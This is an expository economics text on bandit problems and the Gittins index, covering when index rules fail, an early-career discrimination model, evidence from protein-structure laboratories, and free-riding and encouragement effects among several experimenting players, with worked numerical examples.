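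The good-news and bad-news cases differ most when the two indices are tied. Suppose the beliefs are 0.214 for A and 0.6 for B, so that both indices are 7.5. With good news, the firm works on both projects, and the tie lasts until a payment comes or the firm gives up. With bad news, it must pick one, and that project's index moves ahead at once. The firm is indifferent between the two because either choice is worth 7.14, but there is a 21% chance that it will never try B if it picks A, and a 60% chance that it will never try A if it picks B.

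Dividing effort 1 to 10, as the firm does with good news, is worth only 6.94, even though it keeps the two indices tied as they rise and so seems to follow the rule. If only one project is good, the firm leaves it partly idle while it waits for the other to break down. A firm that works in short periods wouldn't split its effort this way, because after a quiet period on A, A's index is strictly higher and the next period goes to A as well.

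### Near-equal workers

If the arms are people, it matters a great deal to them which one the decision-maker picks at a near-tie. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, Review of Economic Studies, 2026) studies an employer who has one task to assign at each moment and two workers from different social groups, *a* and *b*. Each worker is either highly productive or not, and nobody, including the workers, knows which. The employer believes *a* is slightly more likely to be highly productive.

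The employer earns v per unit of time from a productive worker, nothing from an unproductive one and s from a safe alternative. A worker earns a fixed wage only while he has the task. A productive worker produces breakthroughs at rate λh, an unproductive one causes breakdowns at rate λℓ, and one event of either kind reveals which type he is. Because these rates and payoffs are the same for both workers, each worker's index is the same increasing function of the probability that he is productive. The employer therefore always prefers the worker who is more likely to be productive, and the first task goes to *a*.

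When breakthroughs are the more frequent kind of news, the belief about *a* falls while nothing happens. It reaches the belief about *b* after a "grace period" of

t* = ln[p_a(1 − p_b)/((1 − p_a)p_b)]/(λh − λℓ).

If p_a = 0.5, p_b = 0.49, λh = 1 and there are no breakdowns, the grace period lasts 0.04 units of time, and *a* has a 2% chance of a breakthrough during it. If *a* has none, the employer then splits the task equally, as the sharing rule requires for equal arrival rates. As p_b approaches p_a, the length of the grace period and the difference in the workers' expected earnings both shrink to zero. Bardhi and colleagues call this kind of learning self-correcting.

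When breakdowns are more frequent, the employer keeps *a* until he has one. Worker *b* gets a chance only if *a* is unproductive, which has probability 1 − p_a, and only after a breakdown has shown it, which multiplies the value of his opportunity by λℓ/(r + λℓ). As p_b approaches p_a, the ratio of *b*'s expected lifetime earnings to *a*'s therefore approaches

(1 − p_a)·λℓ/(r + λℓ).

With p_a = 0.5, λℓ = 1 and r = 0.1, *b* can expect to earn 45% of what *a* earns, however small the initial difference between them. Even if the employer could spot an unproductive worker immediately, the ratio would rise only to 50%. The ratio falls as both workers become more likely to be productive. With p_a = 0.9 it can't exceed 10%, because the employer will probably never have a reason to replace *a*.

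Bardhi and colleagues associate good news with "star jobs", such as sales or entertainment, where rare successes reveal talent, and bad news with "guardian jobs", such as flying a plane or routine surgery, where rare failures reveal a lack of it. If the theory is right, small prejudices should matter far more for pilots than for salespeople.

Bardhi and colleagues prove that, for any fixed difference in beliefs, the earnings gap changes smoothly with the arrival rates. Only in the limit of identical workers does the gap jump from zero to a large number as soon as breakdowns become as frequent as breakthroughs. The length of the grace period explains the smooth change. If λh = 0.505 and λℓ = 0.495 in the example, the grace period lasts 4 units of time instead of 0.04, so the correction comes too late to help *b* much.

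### How far the result extends

The spiral still occurs under several changes to the model. For example, the outcome is the same if the workers are equally likely to be productive but the employer wrongly rates *b* a little lower.

It also survives in a large market with many employers, more workers than tasks and wages that adjust. Employers with breakdown learning hire from group *a* first and replace anyone who fails with another member of group *a*, until none is left untried. The scarcer the tasks, the longer group *b* waits, and the larger the gap. The *b*-workers can't get around this by accepting lower pay, because competition from near-identical rivals already keeps the *a*-workers' initial earnings no higher than they would be without a job. Every period without a breakdown then raises an *a*-worker's reputation and future wage, while a *b*-worker's reputation doesn't change. Allowing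 moderately negative wages doesn't help the *b*-workers either, because the *a*-workers are just as willing to pay for the chance to prove themselves, and only the employers benefit.

The most hopeful finding for policy is that when workers are nearly equal, an employer who couldn't see which group each belongs to would earn almost as much, and the workers' expected earnings would be equal. A pass-fail interview does much less to equalize them. Even if it is almost perfectly accurate, *b* goes first only if he passes and *a* fails, which happens at most a quarter of the time. A finely graded score can bring his chance of going first close to one half.

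Bardhi and colleagues also suggest that employers could give the task to *b* until the two beliefs are equal, which they say can narrow the gap permanently. They call this remedy fragile because it reverses the discrimination if it lasts too long. Stopping at the right time does not remove the fragility, because a tie is unstable under breakdown learning, as the example of A and B showed. Once the beliefs are equal, the employer must still choose someone, and that worker pulls ahead. Only a fair draw at that point gives both workers the same prospects.

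Letting workers invest in their productivity before they start can make matters worse. The worker the employer will try first gains more from being productive, so he invests more, which justifies the employer's preference. There is also an equilibrium in which *b* invests slightly more and the workers end up equal, but it requires the employer to randomize in *b*'s favor with exactly the right probability.

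The theory is weaker for inconclusive news. Self-correction holds whenever successes are more frequent for productive workers. For inconclusive breakdowns, Bardhi and colleagues prove that a gap remains if

p_a·λh/(r + λh) + (1 − p_a)·λℓ/(r + λℓ) < 1/2,

a condition that holds only if the players are impatient or events are rare. With p_a = 1/3, λh = 0.5 and λℓ = 1, the left side is 0.44 at r = 1 and 0.88 at r = 0.1, so the proof covers only the less patient case. Their simulations suggest that the gap persists more widely.

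The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the employer learns equally fast about both workers. Without it, the employer might start with the worker who has the lower belief, just as the firm starts with A. The empirical support is indirect so far. Bardhi and colleagues cite pay and referral gaps between male and female doctors that fit their predictions, but they haven't measured whether gaps are larger in occupations where failures are easier to see than successes. They propose an index of the relative visibility of failures to allow this test.

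### When one can always think of something new

So far the firm has had a fixed list of projects, but a decision-maker who is losing faith in an approach can often look for another one. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) studies someone who wants to solve a problem once, for a prize of 1, and can pay a cost c at any time to think of a new approach. Each approach is independently valid with probability ν0. Work on a valid approach produces the solution at rate λ, and work on a flawed one produces nothing.

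If λ is known, the index still works. An approach that nobody has thought of yet is another arm, whose first use costs c. Its index never changes because there is always another just like it, so it serves as the safe arm. The solver works on an approach until its index falls to that of a new one, which happens after a fixed amount of effort K*, and then pays c to start a new one. The solver never returns to an old approach, because its index stays the same after the solver leaves it.

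K* is longer when the cost c is higher and shorter when λ is higher, but greater impatience can lengthen or shorten it. A very patient solver spends a long time on each approach, because solving the problem sooner is worth little compared with the cost of another idea. A somewhat less patient solver moves on faster, but a very impatient one stays longer to put off paying c.

The Gittins index no longer applies when the solver doesn't know how hard the problem is. In Wu's full model, the solution arrives at rate λE on a valid approach if the problem is easy and at a lower rate λH if it is hard. A failure may therefore mean that the approach is invalid or that the problem is hard. If the solver gives up on approach 1 and then works on approach 2 without success, the problem looks harder. The failure of approach 1 is then weaker evidence against it, so the belief that approach 1 is valid rises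 even though nobody has worked on it since. The arms are no longer independent, and the state of an idle arm can change.

Wu finds the best policy without an index. It always works on the approaches that have had the least effort so far, divides effort equally among those that are tied, and thinks of a new approach when all n existing ones have had an amount K*_n, which rises with n. In one of Wu's examples, with r = 1, c = 0.1, ν0 = 0.75, λE = 2 and λH = 1, each difficulty equally likely, an unsuccessful solver proceeds as follows:

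- until time 1.06, the solver works on approach 1;
- from 1.06 to 2.12, on approach 2;
- from 2.12 to 2.25, on both, with half the effort each;
- after 2.25, on approach 3.

Wu's condition for K* gives a threshold of about 0.79 if the solver knows the problem is easy and about 1.53 if the solver knows it is hard. When the solver is uncertain, the threshold lies between these values and rises from 1.06 to 1.125 as failures accumulate.

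A simple index-style ranking still works for existing approaches, because the one with the least failed effort is always the best to work on, whatever the problem's difficulty. A new approach has no fixed value, because its prospects depend on everything the solver has tried. If a hard problem is still solvable, the solver never stops thinking of new approaches. When many approaches have failed after much work, the most likely explanation is that all of them were flawed, and work on flawed approaches gives no information about difficulty. The solver's beliefs about the problem therefore drift back toward their starting point, where a new approach was worth trying. If a hard problem is impossible (λH = 0), the solver eventually stops looking for new approaches and keeps working on the old ones.

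### Whether real decision-makers follow the index

In *Exploration versus exploitation*, Hudja and Woods (2024) had laboratory subjects choose between a safe arm and a risky arm with conclusive good news, and varied the starting belief, the safe payoff and the discount factor. Subjects responded in the direction the theory predicts, but they reacted too weakly to the starting belief and the safe payoff, and they typically explored less than they should have. The experiment has only one risky arm, so it can't show whether people would switch back and forth between A and B at the right times.

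The best evidence on choosing among many uncertain projects comes from the Protein Structure Initiative, on which the US National Institutes of Health spent $1.3 billion between 2000 and 2015. In *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, Zhuo studies the program's laboratories, which tried to determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Each protein is an arm, and each experimental trial is one use of it. About 98% of trials failed, and only the first success on a protein was worth anything. The records cover almost a million trials on more than 300,000 proteins.

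Zhuo focuses on the four largest laboratories from 2005 onward. To reconstruct what they believed on a given day, Zhuo trains a machine-learning model, of the kind the laboratories used, on the trials completed before that day. Each candidate rule scores every possible trial by adding its expected reward, some random noise and, under most rules, a bonus for exploration. Zhuo then estimates the parameters that make the laboratories' actual choices most likely. The table gives the log-likelihoods in thousands, and numbers closer to zero mean a better fit.

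| Laboratory | Myopic rule | Gittins index (approximate) | Bonus that shrinks with each trial | The same, with a penalty for neglected projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | −1,349 | −1,304 | −533 | −213 |
| Illinois | −678 | −556 | −271 | −158 |
| New Jersey | −653 | −538 | −197 | −119 |
| New York | −738 | −640 | −338 | −286 |

The Gittins index does only slightly better than the myopic rule. The best fit comes from a version of UCB1, a well-known rule whose name stands for "upper confidence bound". It adds a bonus that is large for a new project and shrinks as the trials add up, and Zhuo's version also subtracts a penalty that grows with the time since the project's last trial. For trials that the laboratories actually ran, this rule gives an average probability of 70% to 91%, against 54% to 65% for the Gittins index. It predicts later choices about as well, with 73% to 87% in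 years that Zhuo left out of the estimation. (The New York records contain many misordered dates, so the figures for that laboratory are less reliable.)

The penalty for neglected projects is the clearest departure from the Gittins index. In the standard problem, an unused arm's index doesn't change, so the time since its last trial shouldn't matter. But the laboratories faced a different problem, because new proteins kept arriving, scientific progress changed the chances of success, and a trial on one protein was evidence about similar ones. The index isn't generally optimal under those conditions, so a laboratory that ignored it wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

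Zhuo's simulations of the reward from each rule support the same conclusion. In California, the approximate index would have earned about 10% more than the best-fitting rule, but a still simpler policy, which tries every project once and then follows the myopic rule, would have earned 28% more. The index would have earned 42% less than the best-fitting rule in Illinois and 37% less in New Jersey. The simulations value each structure using the weights implied by the best-fitting rule, which may bias the comparison in that rule's favor.

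The test also put the index at a disadvantage. Zhuo approximates it with a fixed discount factor of 0.95, whereas the winning rule has two parameters fitted to the data. The model's periods are days, and at 0.95 per day a reward a month away counts for only about a fifth of its value. Discounting this steep gives little weight to exploration, which the laboratories clearly valued, so a version with an estimated discount factor might have fitted their choices better.

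## Checking whether an index can be used at all

The theorem doesn't cover the protein laboratories' problem, which is not unusual. Scully and Terenin mention that Tor Lattimore, in a course on related methods, called the problems that the index solves the "miraculous case". When one of the theorem's conditions fails, the arm with the highest index may still be the right choice, a different simple rule may work instead, or there may be no way to score the arms separately.

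### Does one arm carry news about another?

In Presman and Sonin's symmetric problem, a lack of news on one arm raises the belief that the other is good. The Gittins index theorem doesn't apply, because the belief about the idle arm changes. Choosing the arm with the highest index is still optimal, because the myopic policy is optimal and always chooses the same arm.

Donchev proves that this remains true when only one arm pays and the two arms swap roles at random times. Suppose the good arm pays once per unit of time on average and swaps occur at rate 0.1. Just after a payment, the controller knows which arm is good. If no further payment comes, the probability that the same arm is still good falls to one half in about 2.5 units of time, and the controller then divides effort equally until the next payment.

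Francetich (2014), in *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, adds running costs. Exactly one of two projects can succeed, as when a researcher looks for both a proof and a counterexample. Suppose that the right project pays 10 per unit of time, in payments that arrive at rate 1, and that running either project costs 8. If the firm can run only one project at a time, its patience matters a great deal:

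- At r = 1, a firm that starts with a belief of 0.9 in the first project gives up after 1.5 units of time without a payment, when its belief has fallen to 2/3. It never tries the second project, although one of the two is certain to be profitable.
- At r = 0.1, the firm never gives up. After 2.2 units of time its belief reaches one half, and it then divides its time equally.

Following the index leads to the same choices here. A belief of 2/3 is exactly the cutoff for a single project with these payoffs, and the other project, at 1/3, is below it.

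The index is less helpful if the firm can pay 16 to run both projects at once. Francetich shows that the patient firm should do so whenever its belief is between 0.46 and 0.54. At a belief of one half, running both is worth 1.27 per unit of time, compared with 1.17 for dividing time between them. Running both loses 6 per unit of time until the first payment, but that payment comes twice as fast. If each project cost 3 instead of 8, the firm would run both at any belief between 0.24 and 0.76. Even with independent arms, using several of the highest-ranked arms at once isn't generally optimal, and Francetich cites a 2001 counterexample by Bergemann and Välimäki with a finite number of arms.

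Dependence between arms hurts the index rule most when one arm's news is mainly about another arm. Suppose a machine pays 10 per unit of time if it is good and loses 30 if it is bad, and the firm thinks the two are equally likely. Running the machine reveals its type at rate 1, and so does a free laboratory test. At r = 0.1, the machine's index is 6.67, while the test's index is zero because the test pays nothing. A firm that follows the index runs the machine and earns 3.64 on average, but a firm that tests first earns 4.55.

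### Can the firm learn about an arm without using it?

The test lets the firm learn about the machine without running it. Lizzeri and colleagues consider the case where work and study are completely separate. The agent then always works on the project with the higher expected payoff.

The table shows what this is worth to a firm choosing between A, at a belief of 0.3, and a safe payoff of 6. The values come from their payoff formulas for conclusive good news.

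| Discount rate r | Value if the firm learns about A only by using it | Value if it can study A separately | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.02 | 7.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 6.41 | 7.09 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 6.03 | 6.92 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.11 | 0.11 |

The gain from separation is largest for moderately patient firms, because a very patient firm loses little by using A to learn and a very impatient one cares little about learning. Separation also removes the risk of permanently abandoning a good project. Lizzeri and colleagues prove that an agent who can direct even part of their attention freely eventually settles on the best project.

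With two uncertain projects, the agent also has to decide which to study. The simplest case is again balanced news, in which good and bad news arrive equally fast. The firm works on B, which is worth 6, rather than A, which is worth 3. Learning A's type would help if A is good, which has probability 0.3. The firm would then switch to A and raise its payoff from 6 to 10, so the expected gain is 1.2. Learning B's type would help if B is bad, which has probability 0.4. The firm would then switch to A and raise its payoff from 0 to 3, so the expected gain is also 1.2. News about A arrives ten times as fast, so the firm should study A while it works on B.

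In general, the agent should study the project with the highest product of the arrival rate and this expected gain. Lizzeri and colleagues express this as choosing the project with the higher λ(1 − p̃). For the project with the higher expected payoff, p̃ is the belief p. For the other project, p̃ is the belief at which the two would have equal expected payoffs, or 1 if no such belief exists. The rule does not depend on the discount rate, which decides whether A or B goes first in the standard problem. With r = 0.1, working on B while studying A is worth 7.09. A firm that can learn only by working should start with A, and earns 6.82.

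This rule can't be turned into an index. Lizzeri and colleagues prove this with three projects, for which the following numbers meet their conditions.

| Project | Probability of being good | Payoff if good | Arrival rate of news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |

If the agent has projects 1 and 2, it should work on 2 and study 1, because λ(1 − p̃) is 0.6 for project 1 and 0.2 for project 2. If it has projects 2 and 3, it should study 2, because even a good project 3 would pay only 6, less than the 8 that the agent expects from project 2. If it has projects 1 and 3, it should study 3, by 1.5 to 0.85. An index would have to rank project 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1, which is impossible.

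The standard problem has no such cycles because learning about an arm takes time on that arm, the index measures what the arm yields for that time, and the other arms don't change in the meantime. When the firm can study one project while it works on another, news about the first is valuable only to the extent that it improves on the second, so each project's score depends on the other project. Small changes in the news rates don't remove the cycle, so there is also no index when one kind of news is slightly faster than the other.

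If good news arrives faster than bad news, the agent changes the project it studies at most once before any news arrives. Suppose the firm has two projects just like A and no safe arm. If it can learn about a project only by working on it, its best policy is to divide its effort equally until a payment comes, and this policy is worth 4.75. If it can study a project without working on it, its best policy is to work on one project and study only the other, and this policy is worth 4.91. Studying the project in use would be a waste because good news about it wouldn't change what the firm does.

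If bad news arrives faster than good news, the agent always ends up studying the project with the larger prize. After a long time without news, the agent is almost sure that the project with the smaller prize is good, and only news about the other project could still change its choice.

### Does twice the effort bring twice the news?

*Optimal Allocation Strategies in a Discrete-Time Exponential Bandit Problem* (Hu and Zou, 2024) studies effort with diminishing returns. In each period the agent spends a share a of its time on a risky project and the rest on a safe arm. A good project succeeds in that period with probability 1 − e^(−λa), so the second half of the period adds less to the chance of success than the first. The project yields nothing until it succeeds. A success is worth γ times as much as using the safe arm forever, and δ is the discount factor.

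The best plan gives the project a share of time that shrinks after each failure but never reaches zero. The belief falls toward the limit

π_min = (1 − δ)/[δλ(γ − 1)].

At the limit belief, the expected benefit of spending a first small amount of time on the project equals its cost. An agent who must spend either the whole period or no time on the project has a higher cutoff, given by the same formula with 1 − e^(−λ) in place of λ. With δ = 0.9, λ = 1.5 and γ = 2, the limit belief is 0.074 and the all-or-nothing cutoff is 0.143.

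The agent never stops, even though each failure makes a bad project more likely. Suppose it intends this period's attempt to be the last. It raises its share of effort a until a little more would not be worthwhile. The last bit of effort is useful only if the project is good and the earlier effort in the period has not already succeeded, which has probability πe^(−λa), where π is the belief at the start of the period. At the best share, this probability is π_min. If the period ends without a success, the agent learns that the earlier effort failed, and its belief becomes πe^(−λa) divided by the probability of failure. This belief is above π_min because the probability of failure is less than one. A little more effort is therefore worthwhile, so the agent makes another attempt.

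The total effort is still limited. An agent who starts at a belief of 0.5 spends only 1.7 periods on the project in total, and a good project goes undiscovered 8% of the time. Total effort is largest when success is neither very easy nor very hard. With the same prior, it peaks at about 2.5 periods when λ is a little above 0.5, and is less than one period at λ = 5.

In this example, the flexible plan is worth only slightly more than the all-or-nothing plan. The gain is nearly 2% at a belief of 0.143, where the values are about 10.2 and 10. If the agent is almost certain that the project is good, the values are 17.53 and 17.50. The paper's table gives 17.57 for the flexible plan, but its entries don't satisfy the paper's payoff equation. Hu and Zou also conclude that the flexible plan always spends more total time on the project, but in their example it spends 9.9 periods and the all-or-nothing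 plan spends 10.

The answer is different in continuous-time models such as that of Keller and colleagues, because half the effort brings news at half the rate. Every part of the effort is equally productive, so the player should use the risky arm fully above the cutoff and not at all below it.

A firm would face the diminishing returns in Hu and Zou's model if it received ordinary Poisson news but could see the results only at the end of each period, because any effort after the first success would be wasted. This matters less when the firm can look more often. In the example, the all-or-nothing cutoff is 93% above the limit belief. If the periods were ten times shorter, the difference would be 8%.

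### Does an idle arm stay as it was?

Suppose one job pays 5 but must be done now, and another pays 6 and can be done at any time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the index is 5 for the first job and 6 for the second. A firm that follows the index does the second job and loses the first, for a total of 6. Doing the urgent job first yields 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4. The index gives the wrong order because it measures only what an arm yields while in use, not what is lost while the arm waits.

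An index can still be used in one important case. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (Fryer and Harms, 2017) studies an arm that gets better with practice and worse with neglect, such as schoolwork or job search. In the Poisson version, the arrival rate of successes depends on the person's unknown type and their skill, which rises while they use the risky arm and falls otherwise. The only alternative is a safe arm with a constant payoff.

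They prove that the person should use the risky arm first, if at all, and never return after quitting. Using the risky arm early brings information sooner and keeps the skill from decaying, while the safe arm pays the same whenever it is used. The index is defined as usual, but its calculation must include the improvement in skill. Suppose the type is known, the risky arm pays 2 at first, and practice closes the gap to 8 at rate 1. At r = 0.1 the index is 8 − 6 × 0.1/1.1 = 7.45. Since there is nothing left to learn about the type, the whole premium of 5.45 over the initial payoff is the value of practice.

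In the standard problem, someone who gives up remains just below the cutoff, so a small subsidy would bring many people back. In Fryer and Harms's model, neglect moves people who quit further from the cutoff the longer they stay away. Fryer and Harms conclude that incentives offered late will bring back few people, and they suggest this as an explanation for disappointing subsidies.

The proof depends on the alternative being safe. With several arms that decay, as in the example of the two jobs, there is a reason to use each one first. Peter Whittle proposed an index for such problems, which are known as restless bandits. An arm's index is the subsidy for leaving it idle that makes the decision-maker indifferent between using it and not. The index requires that raising the subsidy never make it better to use the arm in a state where leaving it idle was already better. Fryer and Harms show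 that their arms meet this condition. Following Whittle's index is not generally optimal, but it can come close.

### Are moving, waiting and stopping free?

Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, showed that index policies are not optimal when switching arms is costly. Suppose one arm pays 10 once and then nothing, and another pays 9 in every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first arm has the higher index, and using it once before switching to the second is worth 91, compared with 90 for using only the second. If starting an arm costs 2 each time, using both is worth 87.2 and using only the second is worth 88. The cost of leaving an arm matters only if another arm is worth moving to, so an index computed from one arm alone cannot fully account for it.

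A partial fix gives each arm two indices. The continuation index is the usual Gittins index and applies while the arm is in use. The switching index applies while the arm is idle and deducts the start-up cost from its payoff. In the example, the switching indices are 8 for the first arm and 8.8 for the second, which gives the right order. However, *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* describes these indices as only partially characterizing the optimal policy.

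Keeping an idle project available can also be expensive because the firm has to retain staff or equipment. *Experimentation with Costly Project Maintenance* (Forand, 2010) analyzes two projects that differ only in how promising they are. The search ends at the first success, and the firm can drop a project permanently to save its upkeep. If the firm could not drop projects separately, it should always work on the more promising one, but since it can, it should sometimes give the less promising project a "last chance" first.

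Suppose a success is worth 10 and arrives at rate 1 on a good project, r = 0.1, and working on a project and keeping an idle one each cost 1 per unit of time. The firm believes the two projects are good with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7. It should work on the weaker project for 0.37 units of time and, if that project has not succeeded, drop it and turn to the other. This is worth 5.88, compared with 5.82 for dropping the weaker project immediately and about 5.7 for the usual order, in which the firm keeps both projects and works on the stronger one until the beliefs are equal.

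A deadline matters too. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) recalls early work by Bradt and colleagues on a fixed number of trials with one known and one unknown option. The optimal policy there does have an index, but it depends on the number of trials left as well as on the evidence. The Poisson counterpart is simple. Suppose the firm doesn't discount, has time T left and can choose between A and a known payoff s. Using A for a short time dt costs (s − 10p) dt and has a chance p dt of raising the payoff from s to 10 for the remaining time. The two balance when

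s = 10p(1 + T)/(1 + pT).

This is the usual formula for A's index with 1/T in place of the discount rate. At a belief of 0.3, A is worth trying against a payoff of 6 only if more than 2.5 units of time remain. A's index therefore falls as the deadline approaches, even if the firm leaves A alone. With two uncertain arms and a deadline, choosing the arm with the higher such index is not generally optimal.

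### A checklist

Before ranking arms by index, ask the following questions.

- **Does work on one arm leave the beliefs about the others unchanged?** If not, track the beliefs jointly. With two symmetric arms of which exactly one pays, use the more likely one.
- **Is using an arm the only way to learn about it?** If not, work on the arm with the highest expected payoff and decide separately what to study. With balanced conclusive news and two arms, compare the arrival rate times the expected gain from knowing.
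- **Can the decision-maker react as soon as news arrives?** If results come in only at the end of long periods, spread the effort and reduce it gradually instead of stopping at a cutoff.
- **Do idle arms stay the same?** If they decay and the only alternative is safe, calculate the index with the effect of practice included. With several changing arms, treat Whittle's index as an approximation.
- **Is it free to start, leave and keep an arm?** If not, compare complete plans, including plans that drop an arm for good.
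- **Is the horizon unlimited and the discount rate constant?** If there is a deadline, the index depends on the time left and is reliable only against a known alternative.
- **Is there just one way to use each arm?** Scully and Terenin give the example of a box that one may either inspect first or take unopened. The index may then be only a good approximation.

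## Several players learning about the same risky arm

A single decision-maker bears any losses from experimenting and receives all the benefit. When several people can see one another's results, each also benefits from experiments that the others run. In the drug example of Keller and colleagues, health authorities in different places each decide how many patients should get the new drug, and they all learn from the first cure any of them sees. Oil companies exploring the same untouched region are in a similar position.

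In this game, each of N players has a risky arm and a safe arm that pays s. The risky arms are either all good or all bad, and payments arrive independently on each. Players see each other's actions and payoffs, so they all hold the same belief p. Each player's payoff comes only from their own two arms, so other players affect it only through the information they produce.

In this example, each player has a safe arm that pays 5 and a project like A, which pays 10 if good and 0 if bad, with λ = 1 and r = 0.1. A myopic player would stop experimenting at a belief of 0.5, and a lone player who takes learning into account would stop at 0.083.

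### What a team would do

Suppose first that the players want to maximize their average payoff. If all N use the risky arm, news comes N times as fast, while each player still gives up only their own safe payoff. For conclusive news, Keller and colleagues show that the players should use the single-player solution with μ/N in place of μ.

| Number of players | Learning parameter | Index of A at a belief of 0.3 | Cutoff against a safe payoff of 5 |
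|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 8.25 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 9.00 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 9.56 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 9.77 | 0.010 |

A team of N thus behaves like one player with discount rate r/N, so its size can change which of two risky arms it should try first. With r = 1, one firm should start with B rather than A. Four such firms that share their results and profits should start with A, because their effective discount rate is 0.25, just below the 0.26 at which the two arms tie.

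With inconclusive news, the team also replaces r by r/N, but in the equation for μ, and this does not divide μ by exactly N. If good arms succeed at rate 1 and bad ones at rate 0.5, μ is 0.486 for one player and 0.272 for two.

### Why the players do less on their own

A player who uses the risky arm gives up 5 − 10p per unit of time. The gain is easiest to calculate at a belief where everyone is about to stop. A success arrives at rate p and permanently raises the player's payoff from 5 to 10, which is worth 5p/r = 50p per unit of time. A lone player therefore stops when 50p = 5 − 10p, at p = 0.083. In a team of two, a success is worth 50p to each member, so the team stops when 100p = 5 − 10p, at p = 0.045.

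Between these two beliefs, an experiment's total benefit to the two players exceeds its cost, but the benefit to the player who runs it does not. At a belief of 0.06, for example, an experiment costs 4.4 and brings each player a benefit of 3, so neither will run it even though their combined benefit would be 6.

Free-riding also slows experimentation at beliefs where a lone player would use the risky arm. If one of two players is already experimenting, the other will join in only if the value of the extra information exceeds the immediate payoff given up, 5 − 10p. When these are equal, the second player's payoff is 5 + (5 − 10p), because the first player's experimentation already provides information of the same value. The second player therefore joins in only if their payoff is above this threshold. At a belief of p = 0.3 the threshold is 7, but even a perfectly cooperating pair would get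 only 5.99 each. So the two will not both experiment full-time at that belief, although doing so would maximize their combined payoff.

Keller and colleagues look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each player's action depends only on the current belief, and prove that all of them are inefficient. Only one of these equilibria is symmetric. In that equilibrium, the two players in the example both use only the risky arm when the belief is above 0.381. Below that, they divide their time between the arms so that each is indifferent. At a belief of 0.3, each spends 38% of their time on the risky arm.

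Free-riding gets worse as the group grows. At a belief of 0.3, a lone player puts one full unit of effort into the risky arm. Two players put in 0.76 in total, three put in 0.57, and ten put in 0.42. Each player's payoff is 5.76 in groups of two, three and ten, slightly above the 5.72 that a lone player gets.

In the symmetric equilibrium, players also stop at the lone player's cutoff, 0.083, however many of them there are. When everyone is about to stop, a success is worth 50p to the player who has it, whether or not others are playing, because it proves that the arm is good. The total amount of experimentation is therefore the same for one player and for ten. Starting from a belief of 0.3, it is 1.55 units of risky-arm time, compared with 2.20 for a cooperating pair. If the arm is good, the equilibrium players fail to discover this 21% of the time, compared with 11% for the cooperating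 pair.

Learning is also much slower in the symmetric equilibrium. Without a success, two players need more than 30 units of time for the belief to fall from 0.3 to 0.1, while a lone player needs 1.35. As the belief approaches 0.083, each player's share of effort falls toward zero so quickly that the belief never reaches that value.

### Taking turns

The players can do better if they behave differently from each other. Keller and colleagues prove that no Markov perfect equilibrium takes the simplest such form, in which each player has a cutoff, as in the single-player problem, and one gives up sooner than the other.

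In the example, suppose player 1 keeps experimenting until the belief falls to 0.083 and player 2 stops earlier. Player 2 then has the higher payoff, because she can learn from player 1's experiments while using the safe arm. At a belief of 0.359, player 2's payoff is 6.41, which is the threshold for joining in, while player 1's is only 6.02. Slightly above this belief, player 2 wants to experiment whatever player 1 does, but player 1's payoff is still below the threshold, so he prefers to watch. Player 1 therefore uses the safe arm at these beliefs and the risky arm at less optimistic ones, which is not a cutoff strategy.

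The equilibrium that results has four stages as the belief falls:

- above 0.384, both players experiment;
- from 0.384 to 0.359, only player 2 does;
- from 0.359 to 0.083, only player 1 does;
- below 0.083, neither does.

This is the least equal equilibrium of its kind. In others, the players swap roles more often as their belief in the risky arm falls. As long as they swap a finite number of times, one player must run the last experiment, and that player stops where a lone player would. The total amount of experimentation is therefore the same as before, but the players complete it faster than in the symmetric equilibrium. Keller and colleagues show that sharing the work more equally raises the average payoff, because the players then keep experimenting together at lower beliefs.

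They also construct equilibria in which the players swap roles infinitely often, in shorter and shorter turns. Nobody has a last turn, and experimentation can continue almost to the team's cutoff. A player who skips a turn loses the free information the next player would have provided, because the belief does not fall far enough for that player to start. The table compares the equilibria at a belief of 0.3.

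| Arrangement for two players | Total effort on the risky arm at 0.3 | Belief at which experimentation ends | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player learns alone | 2 | 0.083 | 5.72 |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 0.76 | 0.083 | 5.76 |
| Finitely many turns | 1 | 0.083 | 5.92 |
| Infinitely many turns | 1 | down to almost 0.045 | up to 5.96 |
| Cooperating team | 2 | 0.045 | 5.99 |

In the least equal equilibrium, player 1 gets 5.72 and player 2 gets 6.12, for an average of 5.92. Player 1 does no better than when playing alone.

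### Inconclusive successes and the encouragement effect

Other players can also make a player more willing to experiment. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris described this encouragement effect in 1999, in a model where payoffs arrive as a noisy continuous flow. A player may continue past the point where a lone player would stop, hoping that good results will bring the others back to the risky arm. According to Keller and Rady, this requires that the player's experiments make later experiments by others more likely, and that those later experiments be useful to the player.

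Conclusive good news fails the second condition. A player can get the others to experiment again only by having a success, after which the player has nothing more to learn from them. If a bad arm can also succeed, a success leaves some doubt, so the others' later experiments are still useful.

In the earlier example, each success pays 10, good arms succeed at rate 1, bad arms succeed at rate 0.5, and the safe payoff is 7. A lone player stops at a belief of 0.179. A success there would raise the belief to 0.304, where the lone player's payoff is 7.19. If two players both used the risky arm at every belief above 0.179, each would have a payoff of 7.29 after a success, because they would learn twice as fast. The gain over the safe payoff would be 0.29 rather than 0.19. At 0.179, the lone player's gain only just makes up for the payoff given up by using the risky arm, so the larger gain makes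 it worth continuing.

Keller and Rady prove that this happens in every Markov perfect equilibrium. Suppose instead that everyone stopped at the lone player's cutoff. Stopping there is optimal only if a success is worth no more to each player than to a lone player. It can't be worth less, because a player can always ignore the others. So after a success, each player's payoff would equal the lone player's. But at that more optimistic belief a lone player strictly prefers to experiment, and the proof shows that all N players would then experiment too. Each would also learn from the others' experiments and so have a higher payoff than a lone player, which is a contradiction.

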